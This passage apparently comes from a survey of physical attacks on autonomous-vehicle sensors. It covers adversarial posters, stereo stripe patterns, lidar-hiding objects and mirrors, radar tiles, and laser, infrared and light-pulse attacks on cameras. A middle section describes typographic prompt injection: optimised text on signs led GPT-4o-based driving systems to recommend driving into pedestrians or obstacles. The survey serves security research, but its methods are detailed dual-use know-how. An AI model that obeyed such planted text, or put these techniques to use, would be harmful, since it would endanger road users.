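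Spatial memorisation also can't explain the whole result, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one vulnerable function belonged to a car that has it. Differences between the research detectors and the cars' own networks probably matter at least as much, though five functions are too few to separate the two causes.

### Generated signs

If one detection is enough, an appearing attack should do much better on commercial cars than the hiding attacks did. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that it does. Its method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, to produce posters that resemble logos or street art. It steers each picture towards something that a detector labels as a chosen sign, while suppressing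 the features people would recognise that sign by.

The team first recorded a printed poster outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at various angles and in sunlight, cloud and darkness. Detectors labelled it as the intended sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. With spatial memorisation, even the night-time rate would be enough, because five independent chances at 47.8% give at least one detection about 96% of the time.

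The team then drove two commercial cars past the posters, ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that did not exist. Between runs, the team had to move the car away and clear its memory so that one success could not carry over into the next.

This result is consistent with the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues reported, because they tested only hiding attacks. The generated patterns also transferred better between models than an older method, which computes appearing attacks pixel by pixel. In a digital test on eight detectors, the generated patterns succeeded 82.7% of the time on average. The older method's attack averaged 17%, although it worked 98.6% of the time on the detector used to create it.

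In a simulator, a car stopped for the generated stop sign in all ten runs and never for the older attacks. The generated sign worked from 30 metres away, while the older attack that the team compared most closely took effect only from about 15 metres, too late to influence the car's decision.

The posters were less successful at escaping people's notice. Of 121 people, 21% thought the generated image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But only 41% thought they might come across the generated image in daily life. A driver would probably not mistake such a poster for a stop sign, but might well notice it.

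### Stripes that change the distance

All the attacks so far change how the software classifies an object. If the car measures distance with a stereo camera (two cameras side by side), a repeated pattern can instead change how far away the object seems to be.

Stereo software looks for the same point in the left and right images and measures its sideways shift, called the disparity, which is larger for nearer points. The distance to the point is Z = fB/D, where f is again the focal length, B is the spacing between the cameras and D is the disparity. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a point 12 metres away shifts by 20 pixels.

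To find the shift, the software compares a small patch of the left image with patches along the same row of the right image and chooses the best match. A patch of a number plate or a dented bumper matches in only one position, but a patch of regular stripes matches in several. If the stripes repeat every 8 pixels, a patch whose correct shift is 20 pixels also matches at 12 and 28, which correspond to distances of 20 metres and 8.6 metres. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as C(x, D) ≈ C(x, D + ns), where C is the mismatch at pixel x for a shift of D, s is the period of the pattern and n is any whole number.

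With perfect cameras, these matches would score equally. Real cameras sample the stripes on two pixel grids that never line up exactly, and small errors from sampling and calibration can make a false match score better than the true one. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to these two steps and show that an attacker can use it to control the estimated distance quite finely, without machine learning. On a commercial stereo camera, the ZED2, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

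University of Florida researchers tested two classical matching algorithms, three neural networks, two commercial cameras and a model that combines stereo with lidar. According to the university's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the same underlying weakness appeared across the algorithms, networks and sensors. Neural networks can use the overall shape of a car to judge its distance, but they are still vulnerable because they also have to match the two images.

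In a driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. In simulation, the team showed the attack working at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour, at which a car travels about 5.6 metres in half a second. The opposite error could be worse, because a car may brake too late if an obstacle appears 20 metres farther away than it is.

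*DepthVanish* had reported a less alarming result a year earlier. Simply repeating a pattern inside a small patch led the software to estimate 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away, so the team used computed arrangements of pattern and gaps instead. Bhupathiraju and colleagues, however, get large errors from simple repetition. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on how the pattern falls on the camera's pixels, because an arbitrary pattern could then easily fail where a well-chosen one works.

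A striped fence or other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error by accident, according to the University of Florida. This gives manufacturers a reason to fix the error even if they consider attacks unlikely.

Computed textures can also disrupt depth estimates from stereo cameras. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that makes the estimated depth of the object it covers merge with the background. The attack worked in simulations and with real stereo cameras. In a full perception stack, it led to missed obstacles and badly planned paths.

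### Vehicles that read

Patches can also mislead newer driving systems that use one large model instead of a separate detector and planner. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test patches against planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. For one planner, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patches mostly caused frontal collisions and never made the planners leave the road or drive the wrong way.

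Other experimental systems use a vision-language model to describe the scene and recommend an action. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put patches on a simulated bus shelter and a simulated highway billboard. They computed the patches using expectation over transformation, with only black-box queries to a model. The bus shelter patch was meant to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and the billboard patch to make it turn towards a concrete barrier. Three driving models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The errors lasted six to eight consecutive frames on average, or three to four seconds, so ignoring brief glitches would not have removed them.

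Vision-language models can also be misled by writing that an ordinary sign detector would ignore, because the detector learns only a fixed set of signs. A vision-language model can understand a sentence on a poster and may treat it as information about the road, or even as an instruction. Using misleading text in this way is called a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by 26% on average.

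In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used text on signs to change a vehicle's actions. They assumed a black-box attacker who knows the system's general task and the standing instructions given to the model. A program searches for effective wording and then adjusts the sign's colours and placement. The attacker can't know exactly which image the car will capture, so the program optimises each sign over several images of a scene. Expectation over transformation is used for much the same reason.

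The main driving test used DriveLM, a system that sends six camera images to a vision-language model and prompts it with a series of questions to get an action. In one scene, the car should wait while pedestrians cross, and the sign is meant to make it go. On images not used to design the signs, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the attacker's intended action 81.9% of the time with a sign and 2.1% without one. InternVL, a smaller open model, did so 51.3% of the time with a sign, but also 33.1% of the time without one, so the signs accounted for much less of that result.

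The team then tested printed signs on a small robot car in a university corridor, with a second robot blocking its way. The correct command was to stop. With a sign on the second robot, GPT-4o output a command to proceed 87.8% of the time, up from 4.3%. In one case it wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then concluded from the sign that it was safe to go. It had detected the obstacle and still recommended the wrong action, so a better detector would not have helped.

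The choice of words mattered more than the sign's appearance. In the driving test with GPT-4o, when the goal was to make the car proceed, the full method succeeded 84.2% of the time. Optimised wording on a plain sign succeeded 66.2% of the time, and optimised colours with arbitrary wording 58.3%. Appearance could still decide individual cases, and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) says the researchers don't yet fully understand why. Bystanders can also read such a sign, which makes it easier to spot than an abstract pattern, but the attack worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English too, so people nearby might not understand it.

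These results apply to models that are now old, and the DriveLM test scored answers to still photographs; no car acted on them. The risk to a real car also depends on how much control the language model has over it. In Waymo's design, for example, a separate layer checks the proposed path, so a misleading poster would have to get past that check as well as the model.

A self-driving car can't ignore all text, because some of it is important. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) illustrates this with edited street scenes. An unprotected model misinterpreted an advertisement and chose to turn right. When instructed to drive forward, the same model did so despite a real "Road Closed" sign in the way. Changing how strongly the model responds to all text would therefore correct one of these errors but worsen the other.

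Text in the scene can also do harm without changing a model's answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a vision-language model reason for longer before it responds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 14 metres during each extra second.

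## Objects and surfaces that mislead lidar and radar

Lidar and radar measure the echoes of their own signals, so an attacker who wants to mislead them through the scene has to change those echoes, not just the image on a poster or the text on a sign. Ordinary objects can do this without transmitting anything. An object's shape affects which points the sensor detects, its material and tilt affect how strong the echo is, and a mirror can redirect the beam.

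### Shapes that hide a car from lidar

Each lidar point marks the place where a beam first meets a surface. Given the beams' directions, a program can calculate where the points will fall on any shape and how they would shift if part of the surface moved. It can therefore search for a shape that misleads a detector, much as other programs search for the colours of an adversarial patch.

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, computed an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the whole car. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one car, and the attack fails if a single good one survives. The program therefore minimises

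Σ IoU(b) · [−log(1 − s(b))] + λR.

The sum covers every box b that noticeably overlaps the car and has a score above 0.1. The score, s(b), is the detector's confidence in the box, and IoU(b) is the box's overlap with the car, the ratio late fusion uses to match boxes. Lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the bracketed term from 2.3 to 0.7. R measures the surface's roughness, and λ sets how much weight the program gives to smooth shapes, which are easier to make.

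The team wanted one shape that would work on any car. It computed the shape using 6,864 cars from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, and tested it on 6,544 others. The object hid about 80% of cars from the targeted detector, while a random object on the roof reduced detection only slightly. The team did all of this in software, adding calculated points to recorded scans.

The 80% figure also depends on what counts as hidden. The study counted a car as detected only if a predicted box overlapped it with an intersection over union of at least 0.7. For a car 4 metres long, a box of the right size falls below that threshold if it is more than about 70 centimetres too far forward. A planner would still brake for such a box, so the share of cars that went completely undetected may be lower.

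The object's success also depended heavily on the detector. When an object made to fool one copy of a detector was tested on another copy that differed only in the random starting point of its training, it succeeded 53.9% of the time, and 73.5% in the reverse direction. Against two other kinds of detector, the rate fell to 20.1% and 8.2%.

An earlier team had tried the easier task of hiding the object itself, in the physical world. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a 3D-printed object whose shape was computed to escape detection at many positions and orientations. The lidar module of Baidu's Apollo software missed it in all 36 frames recorded from a moving car, which is less than four seconds of data at the common rate of ten scans per second.

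Independent checks of these attacks are rare. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues found in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) that few studies share their code or set-ups and that hardware differences make results hard to compare. They built a common test for five detectors, using KITTI scans and the open-source driving simulator CARLA. They also printed one of their objects and put it on a small car, where it misled a physical lidar system, but they left physical trials out of the common test because these are costly and hard to standardise.

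### Placement, and an object that both sensors miss

An attacker can also use objects with ordinary shapes if they are carefully placed. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Yi Zhu's group that puts reflective objects at computed positions near the target. The extra points change the pattern that the detector associates with a car, so the objects' positions matter more than their shapes. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. In an outdoor trial, two drones held the objects in place, but the trial tested only the detector's output, and no car acted on it.

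A camera might still detect a car that the lidar misses. According to *Navigating Threats*, sensor fusion relies on at least one sensor usually providing reliable information. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Yulong Cao and colleagues used a single object to attack both sensors. Bumps and dents on its surface move the lidar points and change the outline and shading that the camera records, so a program can adjust the surface until both the camera and lidar networks fail to detect the object.

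This attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and fusion algorithms. The team also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real cameras and lidars, which showed that a printed shape can keep its effect on both sensors. The collisions happened only in simulation, where a car running Apollo hit the object in every run.

### Surfaces that return too little light

A lidar beam produces a point only if enough light returns to cross the receiver's threshold. A matt wall scatters light in all directions, so some of it reaches the lidar from almost any angle. A dark surface absorbs most of the light, and a shiny one reflects it in a single direction, usually away from the sensor. Either can leave a gap in the point cloud.

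*Seeing is Deceiving* cites work called "Shadow Hack", in which aluminium mats removed lidar points and misled object detectors. The resulting gap can mislead a detector because real objects also leave gaps when they block beams that would otherwise reach the ground behind them. The researchers tested the mats in a simulator and in a basic outdoor trial.

Foil also reflects radar waves strongly, so it can affect more than one sensor. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that combines foil with stickers to mislead radar, lidar and camera together.

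### Mirrors and the wrong direction

A flat mirror redirects a lidar beam, but the lidar still calculates positions as if the beam had travelled in a straight line. Suppose a mirror stands 6 metres from the lidar and reflects the beam towards a van 4 metres from the mirror. The echo returns by the same route, so the lidar measures 10 metres and places a point at that distance in the direction it aimed the beam, 4 metres behind the mirror.

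For a whole object, the false points form a mirror image. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, which also presents a defence that removes these points, give the false position of a surface point q as

q′ = q − 2[(q − m) · n]n.

Here m is any point on the mirror and n is a unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. The expression in brackets is the distance from q to the mirror's plane, so the formula moves q to the same distance on the other side of the plane.

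Each false point that a mirror creates comes from one of the lidar's own pulses, and the lidar times that pulse correctly. Pulse fingerprinting lets a sensor recognise its own echoes, so it can't reject these points. The image is somewhat dimmer than the object because the light hits the mirror twice. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light would return an echo 81% as strong as an otherwise equal direct echo.

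A mirror also hides whatever stands behind it. An ordinary board would too, but it would show up as an obstacle, whereas a clean mirror reflects most of the light away from the sensor. *Seeing is Deceiving*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a mirror stood between a parked car and a 50-centimetre traffic cone 4 metres in front of it. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles tested. Autoware, an open-source driving system, marked the space as free because the redirected beams hit the ground and produced returns that looked like open road.

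The car was stationary throughout the hiding trials, so the results show what the software perceived but not how a moving car would respond. A camera might have detected the mirror.

The team extended the appearing attack by placing mirrors at the corner of a junction so that a turning car's lidar would detect the car's own side, which would appear to be in its path. With a small mirror, Autoware reported an unknown object but still treated it as an obstacle. Larger mirrors returned more points, and the software labelled the phantom a vehicle with 65% and then 74% confidence.

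The researchers then let Autoware drive the car, a Kia Soul, at 8 kilometres per hour with a safety driver. In every successful attack, the car stopped for the phantom. The mirror's angle determined whether the phantom appeared well before the turn or so late that the car braked hard in the middle of it. Closed-loop tests on a real vehicle, like this one, are unusual in this field.

The low speed probably helped the attack. According to the study's fitted model, the phantom from the largest mirror is visible for only about 3 metres of the approach. At ten scans per second, the lidar would scan it about 14 times at 8 kilometres per hour, but only about five times at 20 kilometres per hour, which the researchers consider normal near a junction. With five scans, a tracker that waits for several matching detections might not confirm the phantom in time. All the trials used one family of lidar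 and took place in mostly clear, dry weather.

In the CARLA simulator, the team had a second car follow the simulated car. The lead car braked from over 25 kilometres per hour to a standstill in about a second, and the second car ran into it. This happened with all three mirror arrangements reported, including one that produced only about 25 false points. However, the team inserted the points according to its fitted model rather than tracing light off a mirror, and CARLA's standard driving agent controlled the lead car instead of Autoware. The crash also depended on how the second car kept its distance.

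Bouferroum and colleagues addressed some of these gaps by calculating the reflections themselves and running the Autoware driving software in the CARLA simulator. Without a defence, the car stopped for a phantom obstacle in every drive that included an attack. When another car was following, it crashed into the stopped car. They also simulated a mirror that reflected a parked vehicle, which lets the attacker choose what the phantom looks like.

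### How a passive object changes a radar echo

The power of a radar echo is proportional to σ/R⁴, where R is the distance to the object and σ is its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects the signal back to the radar. The fourth power appears because the signal spreads out on the way to the object and the echo spreads out again on the way back.

A small object can have a large radar cross-section. In *A Metalens-based Bicycle Safety Reflector for Autonomous Vehicle Radars*, Ghasemi, Hester and Eid (2026) describe a passive tag they built, which makes cyclists easier to detect. The tag weighs 0.61 grams and sends car radar signals back towards their source. It remained detectable beyond 70 metres. Its flat lens increased the cross-section by about 15 decibels, or 33 times. By the formula above, a radar could detect it from about 2.4 times as far away as the same tag without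 the lens.

An attacker can use the same physics to weaken an echo or change its pattern. In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) studied detectors that recognise a car by which parts of it reflect strongly and which weakly. They covered small areas of a car with metal tiles at different tilts. They modelled the echo from each tile as proportional to exp(−θ²/2σₜ²), where θ is the angle between the strongest reflection and the direction back to the radar, and σₜ describes how widely the tile scatters the signal. A slight tilt therefore sends much of the signal away from the radar. Radar waves pass through thin paper, so a poster can cover the tiles.

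The team mounted a development radar on a car and drove it towards a parked saloon, starting 20 metres away and stopping at 2 metres. It made ten approaches in each of four places, with and without the tiles. A neural network detected the saloon in 95% of radar frames without the tiles and in 7% with them. Two randomly tilted metal boards with twice the area hid the saloon in only 7% of frames, so the effect came from the tiles' computed pattern and not simply from the metal. In a separate trial, tiles in a backpack reduced detection of a pedestrian from 89% to 5%.

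Tiles made for one saloon car also hid another in 88% of frames on the road, but hid an SUV in only 38% of simulated frames. The tiles change the echo pattern that a network has learned to recognise, but the car still returns an echo, so a simpler detector that only looks for strong echoes might still find it.

The tags in Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MetaWave*, change the measurements that the radar makes before any network interprets them. They work in three ways:

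- **Range:** An absorbing tag can push the object's peak in the frequency spectrum below the detection threshold. A reflecting tag can create a stronger peak at another distance, and the software may then report that distance instead.
- **Angle:** When echoes from the tag and the object arrive together, each antenna receives their sum. This alters the phase differences from which the radar works out direction. A grid of fine wires can also change the balance by blocking waves that vibrate in one direction.
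- **Speed:** A tag that turns or sways changes the phase from one chirp to the next, so the radar can report movement even if the object behind the tag is still.

In principle, an absorber that cut the whole echo by 20 decibels would reduce its power a hundredfold. The radar would then first detect the object at about a third of the usual distance, because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance and the fourth root of 100 is about 3.2.

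Chen and colleagues report success rates of 97% for range, 96% for angle and 91% for speed. They used a simulator to choose the tags' design and position, and tags they placed by intuition worked less than 5% of the time against range and angle. The threshold for speed was low, since an error of 0.19 metres per second (0.7 kilometres per hour) counted as a success. The average errors in range and angle were more serious, at 1.3 metres and 38 degrees.

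### Surfaces that an attacker can reprogram

A metasurface is a panel of small elements that each change how a wave reflects. If it is programmable, the attacker can switch the elements during the attack. The panel needs power to do this but transmits no signal of its own, so the attack is still indirect. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) traces the weakness to the assumption that reflections are natural, and notes that a search of the radio spectrum may reveal nothing unusual.

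Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, used a panel with 256 elements. Each one either leaves the phase of the reflected wave alone or shifts it by 180 degrees, which reverses the sign of its contribution. The panel adds the sum

H = Σ rᵢHᵢ, with each rᵢ equal to +1 or −1,

to what the receiver measures, where Hᵢ is the signal that travels by way of element i. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible settings, far too many to try. The team therefore trained a neural network to predict the effect of a setting, then used it to search for a sequence that reproduced the recorded signal of a person walking, clapping or sitting down.

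Earlier attacks switched between two settings to imitate the frequency shift of a moving person. This fooled software that looked only at the shift but left abrupt steps in the raw signal. The new method reproduces the raw signal, so features computed from it also look right. In one test where the attacker could only listen from a nearby antenna, a classifier assigned the forged signals to the intended activity 58% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

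These experiments used 5-gigahertz Wi-Fi equipment indoors, with the transmitter and receiver at fixed positions. The attacker's network needed 30,000 measurements to learn the panel's effect from scratch. After the antennas moved slightly, fewer than 1,000 new measurements were enough, but a car's radar moves all the time. *Metasurface-Enabled Superheterodyne Transmitter With Decoupled Harmonic-Free Signal Generation and Precoding* (2025) explains that the false speed signature from simpler metasurfaces usually varies with the receiver's position, which can expose it as artificial, and proposes a panel that avoids this.

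Very little of the radar evidence therefore comes from moving vehicles. The main exception is *TileMask*, which included repeated approaches in a real car. Chen and colleagues sometimes mounted their sensor on a saloon, but it moved in only one test, at 1 metre per second. They did not test commercial products, and their sensor worked at 24 gigahertz, with a wavelength about three times that of the car radars described earlier. No car braked or steered in response to the false reading in any of these radar experiments.

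### Why close objects are harder to falsify

In the *TileMask* trials, the tiles hid the car in every frame beyond 8 metres but in only 80% of frames between 2 and 8 metres. One likely reason is that the radar resolves more detail at close range. A radar that can separate directions 10 degrees apart can distinguish parts of an object about 3.5 metres apart at 20 metres, and about 90 centimetres apart at 5 metres. At 20 metres, the car is therefore almost a single blur that two small groups of tiles can alter, but at 5 metres the radar can pick out parts that the tiles do not affect. Any echo that an absorber fails to remove also becomes 16 times stronger each time the distance halves.

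A lidar benefits similarly because it collects more points as it gets closer to an object. The scanner from the first section puts about 20 points on an adult at 60 metres and roughly 700 at 10 metres. An attacker has to make all of those points match a false shape, or remove enough of them that the real shape no longer stands out. Kortz and colleagues measured the same difficulty under controlled conditions. The panel's error was about 0.02% of the signal's energy when it had to match one value at a time. The error rose to about 0.2%, enough for a precise receiver to notice, when the panel had to match every frequency on 16 antenna links at once.

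Late detection may not prevent a crash. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 12 metres to stop even under hard braking, so it cannot stop in time for an object it first detects at 8 metres. The tracker may also dismiss a detection that appears in only one frame out of five.

A mirror that hides an object is an exception to the pattern, because it blocks the view regardless of how many beams the lidar fires. It also hides more as the car approaches. A mirror 2 metres in front of an object hides an area 1.1 times as wide as itself when the car is 20 metres from the mirror, and twice as wide when the car is 2 metres from the mirror and about to hit it.

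## Injecting false signals into cameras

An attacker can also interfere with how the camera turns light into an image, without altering the scene. A false signal can enter at the lens, at the shutter, during exposure merging or image stabilisation, or in the electronics. Depending on where it enters, the attacker may only be able to blind the camera, or may be able to put a coloured band over a traffic light in the image.

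### Glare at the lens

A camera pixel can hold only a limited electric charge, and once it is full, more light does not change its reading. A strong lamp or laser aimed at the lens fills the pixels around its own image, leaving a white patch where the detector cannot find a pedestrian. Automatic exposure control may also darken the rest of the scene. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a variation in which the attacker keeps switching the light on and off, which prevents the exposure from settling the way it does after a car leaves a tunnel.

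Surveys of the early experiments differ on how long a camera stays blind after an attack. According to *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a laser pointed directly at a camera blinded it for about three seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 42 metres. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that a quick burst of red laser light almost fully blinded a commercial Mobileye camera, which never recovered, and that a second team also blinded a camera permanently.

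Glare is also easy to detect with a simple check for an overly bright image, as Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) point out in *They See Me Rollin'*. In a bright environment, the disruption fades quickly with distance from the light's position in the image. The remaining tint has little effect on a detector, which depends mostly on edges and fine detail.

### Light that people cannot see

Camera sensors are made of silicon, which responds to near-infrared light unless a filter blocks it. In *I Can See the Light* (2021), Wang, Yao and colleagues give night vision and cost as reasons to leave the filter out, and estimate that it would add 10% to 15% to the price of a camera. Without a filter, an infrared lamp appears in the image as magenta, which is close to red.

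The team put infrared lamps in a small model of a traffic light and placed it in front of a Tesla Model 3. The car displayed a red light, although people saw an unlit model. This worked only within about 10 metres. If the model was too low, the car displayed an obstacle instead. Any camera without an infrared filter would have recorded the lamps, so this was an indirect attack, like the infrared laser reflected off signs in *Invisible Reflections*.

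The team next attacked the car directly, blinding two of its three forward cameras with infrared light and aiming lamps on a drone at the third. There was one vehicle ahead, but the display showed a saloon, a truck and a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues think the software mistook the lamps for the rear lights of other vehicles. The car alerted the driver only when the team blinded all three forward cameras.

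The attacker could therefore place lights in the image, but apparently could not choose which objects the software would mistake them for. The short range also limits the attack. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour cannot stop within 10 metres, so a false red light would make it brake abruptly and overrun the line. The results also come from an older car with a different camera layout from the current Model Y.

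Infrared lamps can also disturb a car's estimate of its own position. Wang and colleagues installed 74 blinking lamps in an indoor car park and drove a test vehicle there at about 8 kilometres per hour. Its software tracked the car's movement by matching distinctive points between images. The lamps stood out from the background but looked identical to each other, so the software matched the wrong ones. The calculated route broke into disconnected pieces, one of which led into the sky.

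### Stripes from the shutter

Under a rolling shutter, a short flash appears as a horizontal stripe. The exposures of neighbouring rows overlap, which makes the stripe wider than the flash alone would suggest. Simplifying the formula that Köhler and colleagues derive, the number of rows in the stripe is roughly

N ≈ (tₑ + tₗ)/Δt,

where tₑ is the exposure time of each row, tₗ is the length of the flash and Δt is the delay between one row and the next. If each row gathers light for 2 milliseconds and the rows start 20 microseconds apart, even the briefest flash covers about 100 rows. Stripes are wider at night, when exposures are longer. In daylight they can be narrower, but the laser has to compete with a much brighter scene.

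Köhler and colleagues produced such stripes on seven cameras, then added them to recorded driving and surveillance video. With the most effective settings, the stripes hid up to 75% of the objects that detectors had previously found. Standard measures of image distortion changed little because most of the picture stayed intact. The attacker could not see the camera's video and so did not know which row it was exposing. The stripes therefore landed at random heights, so they could disturb detection but not target a particular pedestrian.

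Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, gained more control by using a laser to place a coloured stripe over a traffic light in the camera image. A red stripe over a green light can make the software classify it as red, and a green stripe over a red light can have the opposite effect. If the stripe is too wide, the detector may miss the traffic light altogether, and a car whose map shows a light at that junction can take precautions. The team therefore modelled how the laser changes the image and searched in simulation for stripes that would change the recognised colour without preventing detection.

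They tested the method on two recognition systems and five cameras, including a model used in Tesla cars. At best, green became red in 86.25% of attempts, and red became green, the more dangerous error, in 30%. The attack also worked against a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away, in successive frames. The experiment showed that lasers can be effective for injecting chosen signals into cameras, although Curran and colleagues later wrote, in 2024, that researchers had not yet shown this.

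Keeping a laser on a moving camera is difficult. According to Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the Beam*, earlier laser attacks needed constant adjustment, which made them hard to use in real time. Attackers can light the object instead. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used flickering LEDs to produce stripes on a sign. People cannot see the stripes because the eye averages the flicker. The journal version, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, notes that the attack is a threat only if the sign's wrong label stays stable, so the attacker has to keep the stripes from drifting across the sign.

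### Exposures that no longer match

A street at night can contain both headlights and a pedestrian in a dark coat. No single exposure captures both well, so many cameras take several in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. The short exposures preserve detail in the headlights, and the long ones in the coat.

Merging works if the lighting stays the same throughout the sequence. An exposure that lasts ten times as long should then collect ten times as much light. A steady lamp doesn't break this rule, because it also adds ten times as much light to the longer exposure, and the camera simply records a brighter scene. A pulsed lamp can add a lot of light to one exposure and almost none to the next. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, write the attacked image as

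I = H(X₁ + Q₁, …, Xₙ + Qₙ).

Here Xᵢ is the light from the scene in exposure i, Qᵢ is the light the attacker adds, and H is the camera's merging process, which manufacturers usually keep secret. The attacker doesn't need to know H or synchronise exactly with the camera, but can't predict what H will do with exposures that contradict each other.

The team tested seven cameras indoors from 2 metres away and compared the pulses with steady light of the same measured brightness and with flashes at random rates. Under the pulses, half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and about a third from a Wyze home security camera were at least 80% darker than under steady light. In all ten repeated trials, the pulses also made the Wyze camera switch on its spotlight or infrared mode, as it does in the dark. The other two kinds of light never triggered either. Compared with steady light, the pulses mostly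 brightened the picture on three of the remaining HDR or HDR-related cameras and reduced contrast in parts of the picture on another.

The seventh camera, which did not merge exposures, served as a check. Under pulsed light, 27% of its frames still lost at least half their brightness compared with steady light, but only 1% lost 80% or more. Merging may therefore explain the near-black frames, but pulsed light also disturbs cameras in other ways.

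For the road test, the team used a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs OpenPilot. The car was parked, with the lamp 3 metres directly in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 90.8%. But in most frames the cone became brighter. A pedestrian became brighter in every frame and stood out more from the background, although glare and a dark band obscured part of the road.

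OpenPilot's display normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it. During the attack, the display showed neither. Domeke and colleagues did not examine the software's internal detections, so the missing path does not prove that OpenPilot failed to detect the cone or the pedestrian.

Distance and daylight severely limit the attack. In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime the brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest distance. The researchers also do not expect the attack to work directly on newer sensors that capture the bright and dark parts of a scene at the same time.

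### Sound and electromagnetic interference

A camera's stabiliser uses a motion sensor to detect shaking, then shifts the lens, the image sensor or the finished picture to compensate. The motion sensor usually contains a tiny vibrating structure, and sound near that structure's natural frequency can make the sensor register a false rotation. The stabiliser then corrects for this rotation and blurs the image.

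If the stabiliser moves the lens or sensor during an exposure of length t, the blur is about fωt pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels and ω is the false rotation speed in radians per second. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a false rotation of 10 degrees per second blurs the image by 3.5 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure. In a 30-millisecond exposure at night, the blur is about 10 pixels, a fifth of the width of a stop sign seen from 30 metres away.

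In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues credit Xiaoyu Ji's team with showing that sound can make a camera's image stabiliser correct for motion that isn't there, which blurs the image and degrades perception. The attacker can partly control the direction and amount of blur, but the blur covers the whole image, so it cannot hide one pedestrian and leave the next one sharp. The attack works only if the stabiliser relies on a motion sensor and enough sound gets through the car's glass and the camera's housing.

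Electromagnetic interference can act on the camera's wiring without light or sound. A changing magnetic field induces a voltage in a loop of wire, equal to the rate of change of the magnetic flux through the loop. This voltage can make a pixel too bright or too dark if it is induced before the camera converts the pixel's charge into a number. On a digital cable, it can turn a 0 into a 1 and corrupt part of the image.

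Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe an experiment in which interference disrupted the data from a thermal imaging sensor, causing errors and loss of service. Disturbing or cutting off an image is much easier than adding a convincing false pedestrian to it. The interfering field also weakens rapidly with distance, so the attacker has to get close to the car or use a powerful transmitter.

### Heat that hides people

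Some vehicles also have thermal cameras, which detect the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. This radiation has wavelengths more than ten times as long as those used in the near-infrared attacks. Thermal cameras can detect a pedestrian in complete darkness or fog, and robotaxi makers including Zoox have fitted them. The survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) notes that driving software often gives thermal detections more weight when ordinary images lose contrast. A false heat signal could then determine what the car detects.

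Bhupathiraju and colleagues presented three attacks on these cameras in February 2026. All use an ordinary heat source, and each exploits a different step in image formation.

The first hides people. A thermal sensor distinguishes thousands of levels of heat, but the finished image usually has only 256 levels of grey. In some scenes, the camera spreads these evenly between the coldest and hottest points, so that an object's brightness is

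I′ = 255α(I − Iₘᵢₙ)/(Iₘₐₓ − Iₘᵢₙ),

where I is the object's heat reading and α is a constant for the camera. Suppose the scene ranges from 20 to 40 degrees and the pedestrian's surface is at 33 degrees. Treating the readings as proportional to temperature and setting α to 1, she appears at level 166. If something at 200 degrees enters the view, she drops to level 18 and almost merges with the background. She is as warm as before, but the hot object has used up most of the grey levels.

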